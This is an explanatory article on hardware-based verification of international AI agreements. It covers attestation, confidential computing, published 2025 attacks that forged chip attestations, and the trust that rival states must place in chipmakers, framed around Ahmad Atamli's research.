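# Ahmad Atamli and the limits of hardware-based verification of AI agreements

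## What is hardware-based verification, and what has Ahmad Atamli contributed to it?

Hardware-based verification uses secure chips, or devices attached to them, to check whether AI computations follow agreed rules, rather than relying on the word of whoever runs the computers. Researchers in this field are most concerned with its use in international agreements. For example, two states might agree to test every large AI model before deploying it, and each would want evidence that the other was complying. The party that must show its compliance is called the Prover, and the party that checks is called the Verifier. In a mutual agreement, each state has both roles.

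A Verifier can learn roughly how much computing power a rival has from satellite images of data centers and power lines, and intelligence services can find out more. It is harder to tell what the chips are computing, because the same processors can train a banned model one week and run a permitted one the next, with no difference visible by satellite. In the July 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that even good spying is unlikely to give a state steady access to the details of everything a rival computes. Full access for inspectors would solve this problem, but it would also expose model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), company secrets and perhaps military secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and they consider it the central political challenge for some agreements.

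Their way around it starts with the chips. Data and algorithms are hard to track, but a chip is a physical object, and AI cannot run without one. If the chip could provide trustworthy evidence of what it computed, a Verifier might learn that the rules were kept without learning anything else.

### Remote attestation, step by step

The basic tool is remote attestation, in which a device produces a signed report of its hardware and the code it is running, and a remote party checks the report. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual exchange, which would go as follows for an AI chip in the Prover's data center.

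The Verifier sends a challenge that contains a fresh random number. The reply must include that number, so the Prover cannot replay an old, honest report. The device then measures itself, which means it computes cryptographic hashes of its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) and of the program loaded on it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes.

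The device then signs the measurements and the random number with a private key that only its protected part can reach. This key depends on the device's root of trust, the secret key and protected circuitry on which all its later security claims rest. Some manufacturers fuse such a secret into the chip. When the Verifier receives the report, it checks that the signature is valid and that a chain of certificates ties the signing key to a known manufacturer. It then compares the measurements with a list of expected values for approved firmware and code.

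If everything matches, the Verifier has good reason to believe that a genuine device of a certain make had the approved code loaded when it answered. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* gives the example of a chip proving that it is a real Nvidia product with the latest security updates.

This is useful but narrow. A matching hash identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is free of flaws. The signature can be trusted only as far as the key is secret, and the key sits in a building that the Prover controls. Attestation also covers only the chips that receive a challenge. Results from ten thousand declared chips are no evidence about another thousand undeclared ones in a warehouse, which is why Harack and colleagues still want satellites and intelligence services to look for undeclared sites.

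The list of expected values is also hard to keep current. Atamli's doctoral thesis, *Partitioning the Trusted Computing Base of Applications on Commodity Systems* (2017), cites measurements that Lyle and Martin took from a web server and a client PC. They counted 1,137 changes in 32 months, more than one a day. After each change, the checking party must update its records or it will reject a legitimate machine. Atamli proposed putting the one application that matters in its own protected area and measuring that instead of the whole software stack.

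### Confidential computing and cryptographic commitments

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. Confidential computing means running work inside TEEs, with remote attestation to show outsiders what is running there. In Nvidia's own description, which appears in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026), cryptographic keys tied to the processor create the protected area, and a signed proof shows that hardware and firmware are correctly configured to keep others from viewing or altering what is inside.

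Cloud companies offer this to customers who don't want to have to trust them. In arms control, its appeal is that the Prover and Verifier could both read a checking program in advance and agree on it, and attestation would then confirm that only this program was running. The Prover would enter secret data, the Verifier would enter secret tests, and the program would output only the result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists examples of what hardware might report in this way: how much computing a training run used, which data and training techniques it involved, and where the model has since been in use.

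Because checks often come later than the computation, the Prover can first give the Verifier a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the data without revealing it. One common method is to hash the data *d* together with a random number *r* and hand over only the result, *c* = *H*(*d*, *r*). If the Prover later discloses *d* and *r*, the Verifier recomputes the hash and checks whether it equals *c*. The Prover has no practical way to find different, more innocent data that gives the same *c*.

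A commitment alone cannot show that the data was ever on the chip. A Prover could commit to a harmless training run and carry out a different one. So something trustworthy has to produce the commitments during the real computation, and much of the technical argument over AI verification is about what that should be.

### Atamli's work on where trusted hardware fails

Ahmad Atamli's background is in computer security. According to the University of Southampton's profile *Dr Ahmad Atamli*, he earned a degree in electrical and computer engineering at the Technion in Israel in 2012 and a doctorate in system security at Oxford in 2017. He became a lecturer at Oxford in 2019 and then moved to Southampton to lead its hardware security research. The University of Oxford's page *Ahmad Atamli* also lists a postdoctoral position at the Alan Turing Institute and many years designing secure hardware and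 communication protocols. In 2019 he was also chief researcher and architect of security at Mellanox Technologies, a maker of network hardware, according to the programme for his talk in KuppingerCole's *Secure Identity Best Practice* (2019). One of his current projects at Southampton, IOTEE, concerns trusted execution beyond the main processor.

His papers from the Oxford years, some of them under the name Atamli-Reineh, are mostly about using TEEs well. They are also interesting for verification because they repeatedly describe systems whose security failed even though the secure hardware worked.

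In their 2015 study *Securing Application with Software Partitioning*, Atamli-Reineh and his doctoral supervisor, Martin, examined how to divide OpenSSL, a library that secures web connections, among enclaves. Enclaves are encrypted areas of memory where a program can keep code and data using Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). The study used Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, as its test case. A client could send a small message to check that the server was still connected, ask for far more data back than it had sent, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which sometimes included secret keys.

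The obvious design, putting the whole library in one enclave, does not protect the keys, because the faulty code is in there with them and can still read them and send them out. Giving each secret its own enclave does protect the keys, but ten connections then need 21 enclaves, plus trusted channels between them. Atamli-Reineh and Martin, who concluded that a TEE is "not a silver bullet", preferred a hybrid with 11 enclaves, which withstood Heartbleed when they built it.

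An attestation from the one-enclave design would have correctly identified a genuine Intel processor running the expected version of OpenSSL, but the keys would still have leaked. For an AI agreement, this means that somebody has to examine the approved code itself, and that short programs are much better candidates for approval than long ones.

Samsung's KNOX, which keeps work data apart from personal data on a phone, failed at a different point. Atamli-Reineh, Borgaonkar and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of trusted execution environment usage in Samsung KNOX*, traced attacks on it to ordinary system vulnerabilities and to a design that left much of the TEE's potential unused. According to Atamli's thesis, KNOX relied on a single "warranty bit" to record whether anyone had compromised the phone, and a component in the TEE was supposed to check the bit before opening the work area. Without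 breaking the protected hardware, attackers injected code into the normal Android system and replaced the function that fetched the key, so that it always returned the same answer and never contacted the TEE. Atamli called the bit a single point of failure.

A third line of work, from his time at Mellanox, concerns who controls what an inspection of a computer shows. The patent application *Trusted out-of-band memory acquisition for IOMMU-based computer systems* (Atamlh, Arkin and Paneah, 2019; the filing misspells Atamli's name) describes a security tool that uses a plug-in card to read a computer's memory and look for malware. The card's requests normally pass through a translation table that gives the location of each piece of memory. Because software on the computer writes that table, malware can alter it so that the tool inspects harmless memory instead of the suspicious memory it was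 meant to check.

They fixed this by having the card label its requests as already translated, so that the hardware skips the table and goes straight to the physical address. If something blocks the requests, that is a sign of tampering. Atamli described the same idea in a 2019 paper, *IO-Trust*, with Giuseppe Petracca and Jon Crowcroft. In his conference talk that year, he argued in general terms for "separate trust domains" in cloud computers, because the main processor offers attackers too many ways in. A monitoring device that a Prover's own software cannot mislead would be a small extension of these ideas, but he did not propose one in print. The method also relies on the hardware accepting the card's labels without checking them, which a hostile card could presumably exploit.

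None of this work tested whether secure hardware can withstand attacks by its owner. The 2015 paper assumes an attacker with no physical access to the processor or to the wiring between components, and the thesis also excludes physical attacks as costly and out of scope. That is reasonable for a web server, but a state that owns the data center has unrestricted physical access. Atamli also writes in the thesis that users can believe a TEE's reports if they trust the manufacturer and the design, and that if the authority behind the signatures is compromised, "such a mechanism becomes useless".

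### The Oxford report of July 2025

Atamli's one known contribution to AI governance is his part in *Verification for International AI Governance*. He is listed 26th of the report's 27 authors, who appear in approximately descending order of contribution. According to a note on the title page, each author contributed ideas or writing, but authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Nobody has said publicly which passages, if any, are his. Web searches turn up no statement on AI governance under his own name.

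Atamli also does not seem to have joined the work that followed. Three of his co-authors now run the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*, which planned to release its first hardware design profile in late 2026. The lab's page listed 16 people in May 2026, and Atamli was not among them. Ben Harack, who is one of the three and was the report's lead author, also worked on Ilhan, Withers and colleagues' *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), a survey of ways to check how chips are made. Atamli did not work on it.

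Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, so small sites need monitoring as well as big ones. They suppose that algorithms may improve fast, so that the same number of chips can soon do far more. They expect armies and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret work, and they allow that a future treaty might have to cover even that work in detail. A scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work under easier conditions, but it is very demanding because it has to reach nearly everywhere while revealing almost no information.

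Their main finding is nonetheless that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. How soon depends on the agreement. They estimate that pooling resources for a shared project is verifiable today. They rate the verifiability of rules about what data centers compute, which is what most people mean by regulating AI development, as "No" today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the rating rises only from "Very limited" to "Limited", because weapons move around and armies will not open them to inspection. They also find that research and policy work now can make later agreements cheaper and less of a security worry.

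These are informed judgments, not test results. The authors based them on a reading of the literature and informal conversations across disciplines, and they repeatedly make their forecasts conditional on political will.

For data centers, they sketch two ways to achieve "verifiable confidential computing", an ideal in which a Prover demonstrates that every computation obeyed the rules while keeping every secret. In both, the Prover's data center produces cryptographic commitments to all the relevant data, including code and model parameters. The Prover later reveals the true data inside a neutral data center that both sides have built and inspected. There, agreed programs check the data against the rules and release only the verdict.

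The first route gets its commitments from confidential computing features that some leading AI chips already have, so it could start soon, at least for those chips. The second puts new verification hardware in the network, without changing the AI chips, to make commitments about all the traffic passing through. The technologies it needs are mature, but Harack and colleagues acknowledge many unanswered questions about difficulty, cost and time. States could also run both routes at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat two separate roots of trust.

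Either way, the parties would have to inspect all the hardware involved and then monitor it continuously to rule out physical tampering, which is much more than reading signed reports remotely. The paper therefore seems far from treating today's secure chips as sufficient, and the first research need it lists is to find out how well confidential computing would withstand extremely sophisticated attackers.

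## Can the owner of a chip make it give false evidence?

Yes, the owner can, at least with the server hardware on sale in 2025. By October of that year, three months after the Oxford report, university researchers had forged attestations using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Their method requires physical access to the server, which is hard to get for someone attacking a large cloud company, but the Prover in an AI agreement already has it because they own the building.

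### An attacker the chipmakers did not plan for

Chip security has mostly meant protecting a chip's user from other people. Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, who wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* after a workshop in August 2024, point out that monitoring AI reverses this, because the user may now be the attacker. A state that owns the chips also has plenty of time, unlike a dishonest technician at a cloud company, who has to work around colleagues and cameras. It can take chips to a laboratory, destroy as many as it likes while learning how they work, and then alter the ones it needs.

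O'Gara and colleagues use a scale of three settings from earlier work by Onni Aarne and colleagues. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still don't want to be caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and don't care who finds out. A state that cheats on an agreement while staying in it fits the covertly adversarial setting, since it could leave if it didn't mind exposure. Its wish to avoid exposure matters because many of the defenses below can reveal tampering but cannot prevent it.

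Chipmakers publish threat models, which set out the attacks a product is and isn't meant to withstand. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend confidential computing on its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the widely used H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Intel and AMD, which make the main processors in most servers, also exclude physical attacks on memory. These exclusions make commercial sense because the designers assumed that a data center's operator would protect the hardware, but in an AI agreement the operator might be the attacker.

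O'Gara and colleagues therefore want researchers to retest existing TEEs and secure memory before anyone relies on them for governance. They add that some attacks are getting easier because the equipment is becoming cheaper, including electron microscopes that can image a chip's circuits and ion beams that can alter a chip after manufacture. The growing complexity of chips makes it harder both for an attacker to find the right circuit and for a defender to find what an attacker has hidden.

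### The attacks of 2025

The most important recent evidence concerns main processors, not AI chips. It still bears on AI because Nvidia's confidential computing needs a TEE in the server's processor, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, explains. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The remote party checks a report from Intel's processor together with one from the Nvidia chip, and the Nvidia chip releases its session keys only if the whole chain is valid. Anyone who can forge the processor's report can therefore undermine claims about the AI chip too.

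Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced an attack called Battering RAM around the end of September 2025. It broke both Intel's SGX, the enclave technology that Atamli had studied, and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines (simulated computers that share one server). The equipment cost less than 50 euros. According to KU Leuven, the attack extracted sensitive data from protected servers without leaving a trace. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack affects all systems with DDR4, an older type of server memory, and that an attacker can also corrupt encrypted data or replace it with an earlier copy.

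The same team had already published another attack, BadRAM, in 2024. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* describes how they used less than $10 of equipment to fake attestation reports from AMD's system. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but Battering RAM worked despite them.

WireTap, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targeted the attestation key. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying they took a secret key from an SGX machine "in fully trusted status". With that key, an attacker can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code with no protection.

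The group then extended its work to DDR5, the newer type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report extracting attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which broke the guarantees of both SGX and TDX, Intel's protection for virtual machines. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a newer feature meant to stop such attacks. Earlier research had put the cost of the necessary equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000, largely from secondhand parts.

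Chuang and colleagues also presented an Nvidia attestation from one computer as though it came from another, and ran GPU workloads outside any trusted execution environment while passing Nvidia's check. They could do this without breaking the Nvidia chip because they had already broken the processor whose report was supposed to tie that chip to a protected machine. A Prover could use the same weakness to report an approved training program while running a banned one. The stronger encryption in Nvidia's Blackwell chips would probably not prevent this by itself, since verification would still depend on the processor's report.

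A stolen key also works on other machines. A Verifier could limit the damage by registering one key for each server and rejecting duplicates. The Prover would then have to repeat the attack on many servers, but at these prices a state could easily afford the equipment.

The chipmakers did not dispute the results. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists several generations of its Xeon server processors as affected and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. It had given the Leuven researchers the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

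A real fix probably requires new hardware. To protect much more memory than before, the chipmakers adopted a form of encryption in which the same data produces the same scrambled text each time, and they dropped some protections against alteration and replay. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change this on current processors with a microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions). A 2026 Intel document on memory protection describes a "cryptographic integrity" mode for TDX, but the mode seems unlikely to stop TEE.fail, because integrity checks detect altered memory and TEE.fail only reads it.

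Some cryptocurrency services that relied on TEEs have begun to check where a machine is, accepting attestations only from servers in known cloud facilities or only from individual processors on an approved list. This works for them because they trust the cloud companies more than they trust strangers. Knowing that a server is in the Prover's own data center would not help a Verifier unless inspectors had also secured the building.

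### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as power use or timing, that reveals protected data. In an AI agreement, the Prover might use one to recover a signing key and forge reports, and the Verifier might use one to steal the Prover's model.

Harack and colleagues give an example of the second danger. Readings of a GPU's power use, taken 1,000 times a second, can leak data from an AI model even when confidential computing is on. The same readings would help a Verifier check that a chip was doing roughly as much work as the Prover had declared. Harack and colleagues suggest adding the readings together, since totals still allow a good estimate of the computing power used without exposing the data. They would also keep the readings inside a protected system that releases only a verdict. Even harmless-looking sensors need this care, because a precise timestamp on a loud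 noise or an electromagnetic pulse could help someone locate a military computer.

Other side channels need no extra equipment. A research framework called TDXRay can trace which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses, entirely from the host computer. In its response, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD classes such techniques as already known and outside the threat model of its own product, and advises programmers to write constant-time code, whose timing does not depend on the secret. This helps against many side channels, but the TEE.fail researchers extracted the AMD signing keys from constant-time code in OpenSSL, so a programmer who followed the advice would still have been exposed to an owner with access to the memory.

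### The link between processor and accelerator

Data travels between the processor and the AI chip over a connection called PCIe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* treats this connection as untrusted, because someone with access to it could read or alter the data. Nvidia encrypts this traffic, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100, a Hopper chip, leaves its own memory and the direct links between H100s unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts both. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also reports that Nvidia keeps so much of its design secret that outsiders struggle to judge how well it would resist attack.

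The industry's more general answer is a standard called TDISP (the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol). A protected virtual machine first obtains a device's identity and configuration securely. If it accepts them, the virtual machine and the device can exchange data directly in private memory, which can also be faster. According to AMD, which helped develop the standard, TDISP requires devices to keep a customer's data and work separate from the host's software.

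Atamli is a lead researcher on a current project to evaluate TDISP "against strong adversaries", according to the University of Southampton's *IOTEE* page. The team plans to build an emulator, which imitates the protocol in software so that people can test it without special hardware. They also plan to use formal modelling, which means describing the protocol mathematically and checking whether any permitted sequence of steps breaks a security rule. In addition, they intend to develop countermeasures to software and hardware attacks. The project page lists no research outputs, so there are no findings yet to compare with those of the Leuven and Georgia Tech teams.

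Other researchers have found mistakes in a closely related standard, PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which protects the traffic on the wire. In December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) listed three flaws through which a device could accept old or incorrect data as genuine. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025) reports that at least one of them can also defeat the security aims of TDISP. Intel and AMD products were affected, while Nvidia reported that its own were not. The standards body has issued corrections.

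These flaws appear much less serious than TEE.fail. An attacker needs physical or low-level access, and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* scores one of them at only 1.8 out of 10. They are interesting mainly because the mistakes were in the specification, so a company could follow it and still build an insecure product. Formal modelling is well suited to finding such errors, which is a good argument for Atamli's approach. Formal modelling would be much less useful against a physical attack that the model left out.

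### Making tampering visible

If a Prover with physical access can forge reports, the obvious response is to restrict that access or at least make its use visible. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector quickly see that an attack happened, but does not stop it. Harack and colleagues warn that both are very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend heavily.

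An enclosure around a chip, a server or a whole rack could do some of this. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a fine electrical mesh that detects a break in the casing, and radio waves inside the box whose reflections change if someone opens it. The device could respond by deleting its keys, as some commercial security modules already do. Another design derives the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure makes the key unrecoverable. This also protects a device without power, such as one in transit, whereas a mesh would need a battery.

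Nobody has yet shown that these methods work well for AI chips. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. Its enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving a way in. It also has to let technicians reach broken parts. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a data center with 100,000 enclosures would have about 27 false alarms a day, and a Prover could hide a real intrusion among them.

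Sensors around the hardware avoid some of these problems. Harack and colleagues propose overlapping systems of video and infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers, which could detect someone opening a server but would not observe its computations. They would be particularly useful against Battering RAM, which leaves no trace for a later check to find. The sensors would need protection too, since a Prover who could feed the cameras false images could defeat them without touching the chip.

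Liveness pings are a cheaper check. The Verifier sends each device a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, and the device must answer using its root of trust. A device that is taken away to be modified will probably miss some pings. But AI chips often fail or need maintenance, so a missed ping is weak evidence of cheating, and the Verifier needs other information to interpret it. Pings also depend on the device's key staying secret. After an attack like TEE.fail, another computer with a copy of the key could give the correct answers while the original machine did something else. Harack and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest checking the supply chain and having inspectors present when the hardware is installed.

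### What random inspections can find

Human inspectors could look for alterations directly. They would learn little of a Prover's secrets by walking through a data center, and Harack and colleagues point out that arms inspectors have worked in far more sensitive places. But there are millions of AI chips, too many to inspect in detail frequently. The report instead proposes a thorough inspection at the start, repeat visits after repairs or at the Verifier's request, and random checks.

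A random check is much more likely to catch a Prover that has to alter many chips than one that has to alter only a few. If a fraction *p* of a large stock is altered and inspectors choose *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1% of the chips are altered and inspectors look at 300, the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they catch the Prover about 95% of the time. If only one chip in 10,000 is altered, looking at 300 catches the Prover just 3% of the time, and inspectors would need to look at about 30,000 to get back to 95%.

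The 1% case applies to a Prover who wants to hide a large training run. With 100,000 declared chips, the Prover might need to make 1,000 of them report false information. That is hard to conceal from even a small team of inspectors, so a state that fears exposure may decide not to try.

The rarer case applies to attacks that need only one altered device. Harack and colleagues describe a device that gets inside the protected boundary around a group of chips and exposes large amounts of unencrypted data. They consider it infeasible to guard against this by inspecting finished hardware. A single server might also be enough if the Prover extracts its attestation key and the Verifier would accept that key's signature on reports about other machines. It makes more sense to design the system so that compromising one device is not enough than to hire a hundred times as many inspectors.

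Both figures also assume that inspectors recognize an altered chip whenever they see one. If they notice only half of the alterations, the 95% falls to about 78%. An extra circuit board inside a server should be fairly easy to spot if the Prover has no warning and no time to remove it. A backdoor built into the chip during design or manufacture is much harder to find.

Repeating the inspections helps if the alteration stays in place. Checking 300 randomly chosen chips every month for a year would raise the chance of finding the one-in-10,000 alteration from 3% to about 30%. But a Prover who needs only a few minutes to copy a key can restore the server to its original state before the inspectors arrive.

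### Parallel channels and shared weaknesses

Because each defense has gaps, Harack and colleagues suggest adding other channels of evidence to the reports from chips and records from network devices. These could be readings of power, heat or sound, each with its own root of trust. A single accurate record could then expose the false ones.

How much a second channel helps depends on whether the channels fail independently. Suppose a cheat has a 10% chance of getting past each of two channels. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting past both is 10% of 10%, or 1%. But if one hidden flaw causes all the failures in both channels, a cheat who gets past the first also gets past the second, and the chance is still 10%.

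In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues found that attestation for SGX and TDX, two different products, relies on a single component that Intel signs, so one attack defeated both. The Nvidia check had a separate key and manufacturer, but it also failed because nothing reliable tied the GPU's report to the machine that presented it.

Independence therefore requires more than a second key. Two devices would be more independent than two security features in the same server if they came from different makers, were in different parts of the building, and used keys installed by different states. Even then, a corrupt maintenance team with access to both devices could undo that independence.

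The channels must also be able to detect the same violation. Power readings might show that a cluster was busy when the Prover had declared it idle, but they are much less useful for distinguishing a banned training run from a permitted one of the same size. Harack and colleagues say that even detailed power data does not yet identify workloads reliably. If a Prover forged the chips' reports but kept the total computation as declared, the cheating would go unnoticed even if the power readings were accurate.

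## Must rival states trust the chipmaker and its keys?

Rival states that use today's AI chips to verify an agreement must trust the chipmaker and its keys. A Verifier who accepts an attestation from an Nvidia chip relies on Nvidia to have designed the chip honestly, guarded its signing keys and approved only harmless firmware. The Verifier also relies on the foundry that made the chip and on the governments that could pressure either company. Rival states could remove some of these dependencies by sharing control of the keys, but the need to trust the chip itself is much harder to remove because nobody can fully check a finished one.

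### The chain behind a valid report

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's chain of five certificates for its GPUs. Each GPU has its own device identity key, which Nvidia fuses into the hardware and certifies. When the chip starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which signs the reports. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, an Nvidia authority signs the certificate for the device identity key, and so on up to Nvidia's root certificate. Nvidia signs the root certificate with its own key, so the checking party has to decide in advance to trust it.

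The checking software then queries an online Nvidia service to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, and downloads signed files from Nvidia that list the expected measurements. Customers can run the software on their own machines, but according to Intel's documentation, this local version still gets the revocation answers and expected measurements from Nvidia.

Someone could cheat at each link in this chain, and most of the resulting false reports would look perfectly normal.

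| Link | Who could cheat, willingly or under government pressure | What the Verifier would see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The chip designer | A valid report from a genuine chip that is secretly running other code |
| Fabrication | The foundry or its equipment suppliers | The same, perhaps from only a few chips in a large batch |
| Installation of the device key | Whoever creates or installs the keys | A valid report from another computer with a copy of the key |
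| Root certificate | The vendor, or a thief with its root key | A valid report from a chip that doesn't exist |
| Firmware signing | The vendor | Measurements that match the vendor's list, although the listed firmware hides some activity |
| Revocation | The vendor's online service | "Good" for a key that the vendor knows to be stolen, or "revoked" for an honest chip |

A vendor that kept copies of the device keys could forge reports without the physical attacks that university researchers needed in 2025. Harack and colleagues discuss a registry of chips and their owners, which would help against forged reports from chips that do not exist, since inspectors could ask to see the chips, but not against reports forged with a real chip's key, because inspectors would find that chip in the right place.

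Revocation can also hurt an honest Prover. In an example in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the service's confirmation that a certificate is good is valid for 24 hours. If the US government ordered Nvidia to revoke the certificates of chips in China, those chips could start failing attestation within about a day, and China would seem to be breaking the agreement. Each query also identifies the certificate, so Nvidia could learn which chips a Verifier was checking and when.

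The risks to each state depend on which one is using the chips. If the United States is the Prover and runs Nvidia chips, China has to worry that Nvidia will help the US government cheat. If China is the Prover and runs the same chips, the United States has less reason to worry about Nvidia, but China has to worry that the chips will leak its secrets or shut down on command.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

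On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

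Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building in backdoors or kill switches would help hackers and hostile states. The denial may well be true, but Nvidia would presumably have issued it even if it were false, and the company had no practical way to prove that its chips had no hidden circuits.

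The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of confirming their location before export. Exporters would have to tell the US government if they learned that a chip had ended up somewhere other than its intended destination.

Timing a chip's answers is one way to check its location. A server sends the chip a challenge, which the chip answers immediately using its secret key. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if somebody has copied its key to a computer closer to the server.

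A location check does not let anyone control the chip. But Harack and colleagues point out that armed forces would not want a rival to know where all their chips are, although they might accept a less precise check. The H20 dispute also suggests that it matters who asks for the check. One that two states had agreed on could support a treaty, but the same check looks like spying when it is in a chip that one state sells to the other.

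China could avoid American chips by using Huawei's, but then the United States would have to trust Huawei. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists Huawei among the companies that have built or announced a form of confidential computing. A US Verifier would have the same doubts about Huawei's design, keys and firmware that China has about Nvidia's, and the Chinese government could pressure Huawei.

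The US government is wary of foreign chip factories too. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) notes that most chip designers depend on offshore foundries, especially for the most advanced chips, and considers what several dishonest suppliers could do together. The Defense Department has its own trusted foundry program.

### Why a finished chip is hard to check

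Harack and colleagues argue that a Verifier who distrusts the designer or the foundry cannot feasibly inspect leading-node chips, those made with the most advanced manufacturing process. These chips have tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known method can image them all without destroying the chip. A laboratory can scan one layer with a microscope, strip it off and scan the next, but it is unclear whether anyone could map a whole design this way. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so even if dozens of chips passed inspection, others from the same factory could contain a backdoor.

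Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about destroying a random sample of chips to inspect them. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory could save time by working on many copies at once and stripping each down to a different layer. It could also examine only the part of the chip that handles security. Engineers would then reconstruct the circuit from images of the layers and compare it with the design the chipmaker disclosed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and technically ambitious.

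Whether a sample is enough depends on who is cheating. A backdoor that the designer added is probably in every chip, so destroying one chip to image it would capture the backdoor. If the designer had left the backdoor out of the disclosed design, comparing the image with that design would expose it. A more careful designer would include it in the disclosed design, disguised as an ordinary mistake, and someone would then have to recognize it among billions of legitimate transistors.

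A dishonest foundry, on the other hand, might alter only some of the chips. The alteration should show up as a difference from the design, but only if the laboratory picks an altered chip. The odds are the same as for random inspections of a data center, but here the Verifier loses every chip in the sample. At a rough price of $30,000 per chip, the 300 chips needed to catch a foundry that altered 1% of its output would cost $9 million, which a state could easily afford, though the imaging might cost much more. If the foundry altered one chip in 10,000, the chips would cost about $900 million.

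Designers have also tried to arrange their circuits to make it hard for a foundry to add anything. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) tested such defenses on more than 60 layouts of three open-source hardware designs, using four hardware Trojans (hidden malicious circuits). All the defenses left the chips open to attack, and some were useless. These results are several years old, but the designs tested were far simpler than a modern AI chip.

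The other possibility is to watch the chips being made. Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance to this, because companies such as TSMC and Nvidia lead partly because of trade secrets that inspectors might learn. Their home governments would see the loss of those secrets as an economic threat and perhaps a military one. Baker and colleagues think disclosure might do less harm than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI-chip technology. That is reasonable, but it seems unlikely to persuade a company to disclose the rest.

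### Chips that both sides could trust

One answer is to use simpler chips. Harack and colleagues say that inspectors can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features. Such chips would be slower, and the loss would probably be worst for AI processors and the network hardware that connects them, which have gained the most from recent manufacturing advances. Speed matters less for a small chip that only checks the work of other chips, which is one reason for interest in separate verification devices.

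Joint production would let the parties use more complex designs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes this for "guarantee processors", security chips that would sit beside AI chips and enforce agreed rules. The factory's machines would make only the agreed design unless a representative of an international body authorized a change. On-site staff would monitor production, and laboratories would image randomly chosen chips in detail.

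To get a backdoor past all this, an attacker would have to compromise several machines without the overseers noticing, then rig the random selection so that the altered chips went to a testing site under the attacker's control. Even then, the final round of sampling might catch an altered chip. Such an attack would be very difficult, but the plan depends on rival states having access to the factory. For a guarantee processor, they could build a new factory or convert an old one, but for leading AI chips they would need access to the industry's most secretive factories.

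*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip verification features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Ansari says hardware governance is practical partly because so few factories can make advanced chips, but warns that this may not last. If more countries build such factories, there will be more places to oversee and more governments to persuade.

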